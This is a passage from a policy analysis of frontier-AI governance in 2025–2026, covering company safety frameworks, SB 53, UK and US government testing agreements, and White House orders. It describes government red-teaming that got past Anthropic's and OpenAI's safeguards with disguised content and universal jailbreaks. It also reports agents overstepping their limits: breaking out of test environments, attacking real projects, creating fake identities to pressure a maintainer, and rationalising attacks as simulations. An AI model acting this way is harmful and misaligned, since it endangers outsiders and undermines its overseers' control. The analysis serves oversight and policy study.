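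The text favours the critics, though not overwhelmingly. OpenAI's reading makes some sense because a safeguard ought to match the risk beside it. But the condition about autonomy appears only in the description of the risk, not in the safeguard itself. Elsewhere the framework lists a lack of autonomous capability among the claims a company can make to show it has adequate protection against a misaligned model. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to argue the point in a safeguards report and have it assessed, rather than use it as a reason to skip the report. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary from April 2025, also interpreted High cyber capability as triggering misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, but added the word "probably", so at least one careful reader had found the clause unclear long before anyone had a stake in it.

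OpenAI also treated its two uncertainties differently. It assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule that out. Although it had no robust test for long-range autonomy, it assumed from proxy tests that the model lacked that capability.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No official finding on the allegation is publicly known, so the meaning of the clause remains unsettled. A clearer threshold would be easier to enforce. xAI's framework of August 2025 barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. According to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which sets out the Midas Project's case, xAI released a coding model a week later that scored 71.9%, and said the limit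 did not apply to coding models. If SB 53 had been in force then, the attorney general could have cited the 50% limit, though xAI could still have disputed which models it covered.

### When developers rewrite their thresholds

A developer can also change its own thresholds. SB 53 requires it only to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. No official has to accept the justification, so a company could raise a threshold shortly before a model is expected to cross it.

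Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy six times between the start of 2025 and May 2026, according to its public log (Anthropic, 2026).

| Date | Version | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 2.1 | Added a threshold for substantial help to state weapons programmes, and split the threshold for automated AI research in two |
| 14 May 2025 | 2.2 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
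| 24 February 2026 | 3.0 | Rewrote the whole policy around published safety goals and risk reports |
| 2 April 2026 | 3.1 | Clarified the threshold for AI research, and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development |
| 29 April 2026 | 3.2 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic created to oversee it, request outside reviews of risk reports |
| 26 May 2026 | 3.3 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

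Some of these changes tightened or clarified the policy. Version 2.2, which Anthropic called a minor revision, loosened it and took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Version 3.0 matters most because it dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet the safeguards for a threshold. Under version 3.1, Anthropic remains free to pause but has not promised to.

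Anthropic's reasons deserve to be taken seriously. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Finding that a model had crossed certain thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but the judgements were getting harder. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold had required more subjective assessments than it would like. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, gave the simpler reason that Anthropic could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

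Gallagher accepts much of this account but draws the opposite conclusion, that if competition makes a company abandon its strictest promise, the promise should apply to every company and someone other than the companies should write it. Gallagher's model is American accounting, where an independent board of experts sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended SB 53's lack of detailed requirements on the grounds that the technology changes so quickly, but a board of experts could update its standards more easily than a legislature could update a law.

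The February rewrite may not have changed any of Anthropic's legal obligations. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Anthropic said the framework covers how the company assesses and mitigates the main catastrophic risks, and includes tiers for evaluating models. Gallagher considers it much thinner than the scaling policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. If so, the attorney general can enforce little, because Anthropic's detailed commitments are in the voluntary scaling policy.

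OpenAI made a similar split on 28 May 2026, nearly four months after the Codex dispute began. Its new *Frontier Governance Framework* is now its official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU code. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and, according to OpenAI (2026), includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

A second document made sense because the Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk begins at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company with only the first document might have overlooked many of the risks the law covers. Companies might also promise less if every voluntary promise became enforceable.

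But the legal document is weaker than the older Preparedness Framework at the highest level of risk. Its top tier for cyberattacks has almost the same definition as Critical, the Framework's highest threshold. The Framework's instruction at Critical is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The legal document contains no such instruction. Instead, OpenAI decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and, if it is not, does not deploy the model without further safeguards. The legal document mainly covers models that OpenAI has released, and covers internal use only "in some cases".

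The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase the overall risk. These conditions are stricter than those in SB 53, which requires only that a developer publish the change and give a reason, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

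### Astra and the Critical threshold

A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, Calvin and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) that a model OpenAI was using internally already appeared to fit this description.

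On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a different model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explained why and noted that Astra had played no part in the breach. By 1 September the company was sure that Astra had Critical capability. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. It also took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

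OpenAI slowed its work in several stages, and only some of them followed from the Astra finding:

- After the Hugging Face breach, it stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running where they could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet. It then restored this work piece by piece.
- It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
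- From 7 August, it paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.
- It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

Smaller training runs continued under tighter controls. Many of Astra's workloads were still on hold on 18 August, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By then the company had extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

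OpenAI took these expensive measures before it was certain about Astra, but it is less clear whether they met the requirements of the Preparedness Framework. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI never stopped all development of Astra. It could reply that it had specified the necessary controls by 7 August and paused whatever fell short of them. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Instead, it was still deciding what that threshold required while Astra was crossing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August.

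No regulator had clear power to order any of these pauses. California's SB 53 lets the attorney general sue for a penalty after a violation, but it does not let any official stop a company from training or using a model. A lawsuit over the framework would also have been difficult, because the instruction to halt development appears in the Preparedness Framework, not in the document that OpenAI now designates for SB 53. The New York and Illinois laws had not taken effect, and Congress had passed none of the bills that would let the federal government block a model.

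The European Commission was in a somewhat stronger position. It had gained its enforcement powers five days before the announcement, and because OpenAI had signed the code, the Commission could have questioned the company's judgement that the risks of continuing were acceptable. But its power to order recalls is of little use against a model not yet on the market. The Act's exclusion for research and development before release may also have covered Astra, so an order to stop training it would have rested on a disputed reading of the law.

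OpenAI also decided when to resume the large training run, restarting it four days before publicly confirming that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. In the statement confirming this, it also judged its safeguards sufficient for release. Its evidence included that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator with approval powers might well have agreed, but it might also have asked about the 8.5% of attempts that Astra did not refuse.

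In late August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by having SB 53 require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, but said they might be necessary anyway. Start-ups would bear that cost only if the legislature applied the rules to companies below SB 53's revenue threshold.

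## What do testing agreements let governments see and do?

Testing agreements let government specialists examine some of the most capable models before release, often in versions without safeguards, and tell the developers what they find. The agreements are voluntary and give the testers no power to stop a release. Developers have signed them mainly with two agencies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a small centre in the US Commerce Department. The US centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since autumn 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

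### Who signed and what they share

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American agreements in August 2024. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the centre's parent body, called them the first of their kind in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. xAI's addition was especially notable because the company had published no safety information with Grok 4. By then, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

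Britain set up its institute, AISI, in 2023 within the government's science and technology department. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* names Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary partners. Google DeepMind expanded its partnership in December 2025, promising to share models, data and ideas for joint research (Google DeepMind, 2025). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that all three companies had given the institute access to their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

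| Developer | Agreement with the American centre | Access for UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | August 2024 | Before release, but not for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | August 2024 | Before release |
| Google DeepMind | May 2026 | Before release |
| Microsoft | May 2026 | Not among the companies Narayan named |
| xAI | May 2026 | Not among the companies Narayan named |

Neither of the two American announcements names Meta. NIST reported that CAISI has also evaluated several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI needed no agreement to do this because anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Without an agreement, however, a government can test a model only after its public release.

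The American agreements cover testing both before and after release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, though NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

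Officials from other agencies may take part in the tests, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists. The developer and some officials can therefore know what a test found, but the public learns the results only if the agency or the company publishes them.

### What the testers found in Claude and ChatGPT

The best-documented tests concern models that developers released under stronger safeguards in 2025. Both agencies tested several versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters for Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, before those models went on sale. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes unusually deep access. Testers received models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents, a list of known weaknesses and the classifiers' real-time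 scores. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer of defence.

They found several ways past the filters, mostly by disguising harmful content so that the classifiers did not recognise it. Anthropic patched some of these weaknesses individually. One universal jailbreak exposed a more basic problem, so the company restructured its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

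It is unclear whether Anthropic fixed every weakness before release. The testers found weaknesses before and after the models launched, and Anthropic did not date each repair. In September 2025, nearly four months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic was still improving its defences using another effective universal jailbreak, which the testers had recently built with an automated system.

OpenAI gave UK AISI similar access from May 2025, before it released ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The institute's specialists could switch off individual safeguards and read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations about biology. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). In response, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and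 retrained some classifiers.

UK AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end of testing, anyone developing a universal attack would have triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the account before the attack was finished. This is good evidence that the safeguards would stop a lone amateur, but weaker evidence that they would stop a group that could spread its attempts over many accounts. OpenAI had also turned off account bans during the tests, so nobody tried to evade them.

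CAISI tested ChatGPT agent for ordinary computer security flaws, not biological risks. It received early access to learn how the system was built, but attacked the product only after release, when customers were already using it. In July 2025 it found two flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a sophisticated attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. It then combined them with an attack on the AI model itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

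Nearly all of these details come from the two companies. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and the British institute's page refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI presumably preferred to describe problems they had solved. But a company gains little by inventing an attack that forced it to redesign its safeguards, so these accounts are fairly strong evidence that government testers found serious weaknesses the companies had missed.

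### What a tester can do about a danger

If UK AISI found a jailbreak a week before a launch that reliably extracted instructions for making a weapon, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and offer to test a fix, but the developer could still launch on schedule. American testers are in the same position, and NIST describes the result of its agreements as "voluntary product improvements".

A warning might have indirect legal consequences, because a reliable jailbreak could require a developer that has signed the EU code to revise its Model Report. But neither testing body can enforce that requirement.

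Other parts of the US government have stronger powers than CAISSI. In June 2026 the government temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively barred foreign users from both (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). CAISSI has a role in the White House's August 2026 framework for testing models before release.

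### When a government test targeted real people

The access that makes these tests informative can also make them dangerous. In late July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. The challenge took place on a simulated network, but the institute had given the models internet access so they could download tools, and it had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* found that AI agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs.

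Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

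The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |

One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so these runs were not fully independent, and the 21% may partly reflect one agent's behaviour spreading to others.

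UK AISI accepted part of the blame. Some tasks had setup errors that led the agent to believe it could solve them only by breaking the rules, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where the tasks were specified correctly. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and the institute had no system for monitoring the tests as they ran. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the tests within an hour.

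The agents misused internet access that UK AISI had given them, unlike OpenAI's agents, which had broken out of their test environment before breaching Hugging Face earlier that month. UK AISI had once judged the risk of allowing this access acceptable, and acknowledged that it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved.

Britain's AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designed its tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its evaluation work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI determined that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the most serious cyber capability the company had yet reported.

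One defence of Mythos 5 is that it may have thought everything was part of a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined this by recreating the test in simulated settings. The model often did reason that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar behaviour, though less prominently. They therefore advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

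In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for its predecessor, Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI would have been an obvious choice to check them before launch, but it did not receive the model.

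### The dispute over who tests first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations on 1 September 2026. Kelly, citing the Financial Times, reported that American testers had received the model before its release, and that UK AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model for the first time. The Cabinet Office replied only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Ticong found the decision puzzling because Anthropic had let UK AISI test Mythos 5, which was also restricted to American organisations.

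A likely explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also gave the reason "Because they’re American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

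The security argument has some force for a model that is unusually good at hacking, because American agencies could use the head start to find and fix flaws in their own systems. It is a weaker reason to keep British testers out in the meantime, because UK AISI had worked with its American counterpart on Claude and ChatGPT in 2025 and had needed only controlled access for testing.

Early access is valuable to Britain mainly because the developer can still change its safeguards. UK AISI describes its role as finding risks before they reach the public, and Ticong pointed out that a review after launch comes too late to influence the release. Even a rule that only sets the order of testing could push British testing past the launch. If American tests came first and took three weeks, and the developer launched the day they ended, British testers would get no time with the model before release,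 even though nobody had formally refused them access.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) called this a softer stance on international safety efforts. The reversal did not give UK AISI a right to receive the models.

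### How independent is the American tester?

CAISI faces a different problem, which is its growing closeness to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (12 October 2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. The plan would give Cairncross, whose office had asked companies to withhold models from British testers, a role in running the American tests.

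A White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions about AI. In November the Associated Press described an informal arrangement, in which the White House asked CAISI officials to report to one of its offices. Two former government officials gave this account anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

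Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It has little of either now. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has run the centre since.

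The critics' fear is harder to dismiss because CAISI has stopped publishing its research, including the results of its tests. Congress began asking why in August. If the results were public, outsiders could compare them with UK AISI's findings or with a model's later behaviour, and might notice if officials had softened a conclusion. CAISI does still issue guidance. NIST lists a draft on how to measure uplift, open for comment until 22 February 2027, and advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. The uplift guidance could make trials like Anthropic's test of Opus 4 easier to compare, but the public won't learn from it what CAISI found in any particular model.

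### Britain's testing body without a law

UK AISI has more money and publishes more about its work, including its own mistakes, but no British AI statute requires developers to cooperate with it. Narayan told Parliament in July that legislation could eventually be part of the government's approach, while defending the voluntary system because, Narayan said, the leading companies already gave access. eWeek observed that lawmakers would have to decide whether such a law should require testing only the model or also the tools, passwords and internet access an agent might have. That choice matters because open internet access let the agents in the July incident reach real people.

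eWeek reported that by August 2026 Britain had neither announced mandatory testing nor committed to replacing its voluntary system. In November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement first.

A good argument for this order is that all five companies with known American agreements are based in the United States or belong to an American group, and Britain cannot easily compel them to hand over a model they do not offer there. A British law requiring tests before sale would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. Such a law could cover Fable 5.1, the generally available version of the same underlying model, if Anthropic wanted to sell it in Britain. Until Britain passes one or governments reach a binding agreement, UK AISI's access will continue to depend on the companies and, as became clear in September, on the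 White House.

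## How did the White House respond to more capable models in 2026?

During 2026 the White House arranged government tests of AI models' hacking ability, obtained written safety promises from six companies and later set deadlines for meeting them. These measures were voluntary. The main exception came in June, when the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models.

### From deregulation to Claude Mythos

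President Trump began his second term by revoking President Biden's AI order, and he ended 2025 by directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* calls this a hands-off approach that he championed for much of the term. Federal testers examined Claude and ChatGPT during 2025, but only because the companies had agreed. At an international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios still favoured regulating AI sector by sector. According to MeriTalk, the summit's declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", which matched the administration's position.

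On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to selected companies and software maintainers so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

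This evidence was easier to check than the biology results of 2025. A software maker could confirm that a reported flaw was real, but nobody could check whether a high score on a virology test meant that a model could help someone make a weapon. The government could also use such a model to find flaws in its own networks. Both facts probably help explain why the White House acted on hacking and not on biology.

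Trump privately signed a scaled-back executive order on AI on 2 June. He had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that day that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead.

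### What Executive Order 14409 does

Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns computer security. It assigns tasks to several agencies. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, worked out the dates in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| Task | Who leads it | Deadline in 2026 |
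|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the defence of national security and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the Secretary of War | 2 July |
| Issue directives for civilian federal systems, and help states, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get defensive tools | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 2 July |
| Set up a clearinghouse where government and industry find and fix software flaws | Treasury, with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 2 July |
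| Build a classified test of models' hacking ability and set a threshold | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

The NSA, the Defense Department's electronic intelligence agency, has the most important job. Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the White House science adviser, CISA and others. The Commerce Department, which houses the existing testing centre, CAISI, is only consulted.

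Unlike the state laws, the order does not mention training computation or company revenue. It covers a model only if the model is good enough at hacking, whatever its size, so a start-up's small model could qualify. The NSA's threshold resembles the capability thresholds in companies' own frameworks, except that the government sets it and it measures only cyber capabilities. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because of concerns about biology, which would not have qualified the model under the order.

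Developers have no obligations under the framework, even if their model is covered. The framework was to let them ask the government whether a model is covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and work with it to choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the model early. The order states that nothing in the section on the framework authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release.

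The 30 days of government access come before a model's release to the trusted partners. Some accounts misreport this, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), which describes the 30 days as the period before public release. If a developer planned to release a model to banks and hospitals on 1 October and sell it to everyone from 1 November, government testers could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. The order doesn't make clear when the period would run if the developer skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone at once. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply.

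A month before the order, CAISI had signed agreements with three more companies that covered testing frontier models before deployment. The law firm Ropes & Gray overlooked this in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) when it called the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing. The newer parts of the order were the NSA's role and a threshold set by the government.

The Congressional Research Service said the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find a danger. The order also relied on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested clearinghouse funding for the next fiscal year. Concentrating details of powerful models in federal systems could make those systems a target. JURIST reported that Democratic Representative Don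 Beyer, who later co-sponsored the SAFE AI Act, complained that companies remained free to release powerful models.

### How voluntary was it?

In the same month that Trump signed the order, the government temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Congressional Research Service said the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggested that Congress consider how such action affects companies' compliance. The National (2026) wrote that the White House had not hesitated to regulate Anthropic, even though it professed to favor deregulation.

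Executive Order 14409 neither created nor limited this power, because it leaves agencies' existing legal authority unchanged. A developer that refuses a voluntary review therefore cannot be sure that the government will leave its model alone. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the questions still open by late July, including whether the review process was truly voluntary, how it would work, and which models it would cover.

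The government is also a customer of AI developers. On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Companies that want federal contracts therefore have a reason to cooperate with federal tests, and the government has a reason not to delay models its own agencies want to use. Law firms took the framework seriously. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules, and said the framework could become a foundation for more substantial oversight.

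### The unpublished testing framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the test metrics were also secret.

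Public information about the tests comes mainly from the order and officials' brief remarks. The tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, and the government invites companies to take part before they release a model widely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that talks about the next steps were under way when the framework was finished. The framework was finished only weeks after OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, which made the secrecy around it look worse. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy.

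The order describes the benchmark as classified, but not the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to fail on purpose and so avoid being covered, and detailed attack scenarios could help criminals. Publishing the framework's rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result would not create these risks.

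In September a coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that the secrecy favored large companies because they had read the rules, while most developers of open-source models had been left out of the preview. A small developer that has never seen the framework can't tell how to ask for a review or how much time to set aside for one. Open-source developers also usually release a model to everyone at once, which fits badly with a process built around early access for chosen partners.

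The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News, and apparently remained so in early December. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models have gone through it or whether any company has refused.

### A proposal for outside assessors

The most detailed critique of the order came on 9 October from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It also objects that there are no published criteria for a "trusted partner", so nobody can assess whether a company deserves early access to a model that may be very good at breaking into computers.

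FAS would keep the order's voluntary approach and make two changes:

- The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit organisations that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.
- NIST, CAISI's parent agency, would publish the qualifications for a trusted partner, in consultation with the NSA and CISA.

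The first change would add time and cost. FAS considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Such an assessor might well notice a badly designed test, but it would be less able to resist a political decision to ignore the result. An outside check would help most when the NSA wrongly decides that a model is not covered, because then no review happens. If the NSA wrongly decides that a model is covered, the developer loses at most a few weeks, and only if the developer agrees to take part.

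The second change is easier to support because a public list of qualifications would reveal little that an attacker could use and would make it harder for officials to reward favoured companies with early access. Neither change deals with a developer that chooses not to take part, or with dangers other than hacking.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments. On 29 September the White House obtained broader promises when Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Later government statements list SpaceX instead of xAI, which SpaceX had absorbed in February. Microsoft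 and Amazon did not sign.

Trump posted the two-page accord online, so the complaint about a missing text applies to the August framework and not to this one. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
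2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord is broader than the executive order. It covers biology and chemistry, the subjects of the 2025 announcements, and unlike most of the state duties, it applies during training. But its four layers set no capability threshold and no point at which a company must hold back a model or stop training it. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's monitoring had correctly detected a very dangerous model, the accord would let the company decide what to do next.

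The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations.

The accord provides no penalty for signatories that break their promises. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. A broken promise could still lead to a deception claim, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, helps lead the president's AI task force. California could also enforce any promise that a company copied into its SB 53 framework. The administration has not announced that it would treat a breach in either way.

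Even supporters of the accord reacted differently. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

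### A task force and the first deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the task force, named the Super Intelligence Force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and the trade commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, were to lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Its first action followed an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). By mid-October the task force had adopted a charter and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

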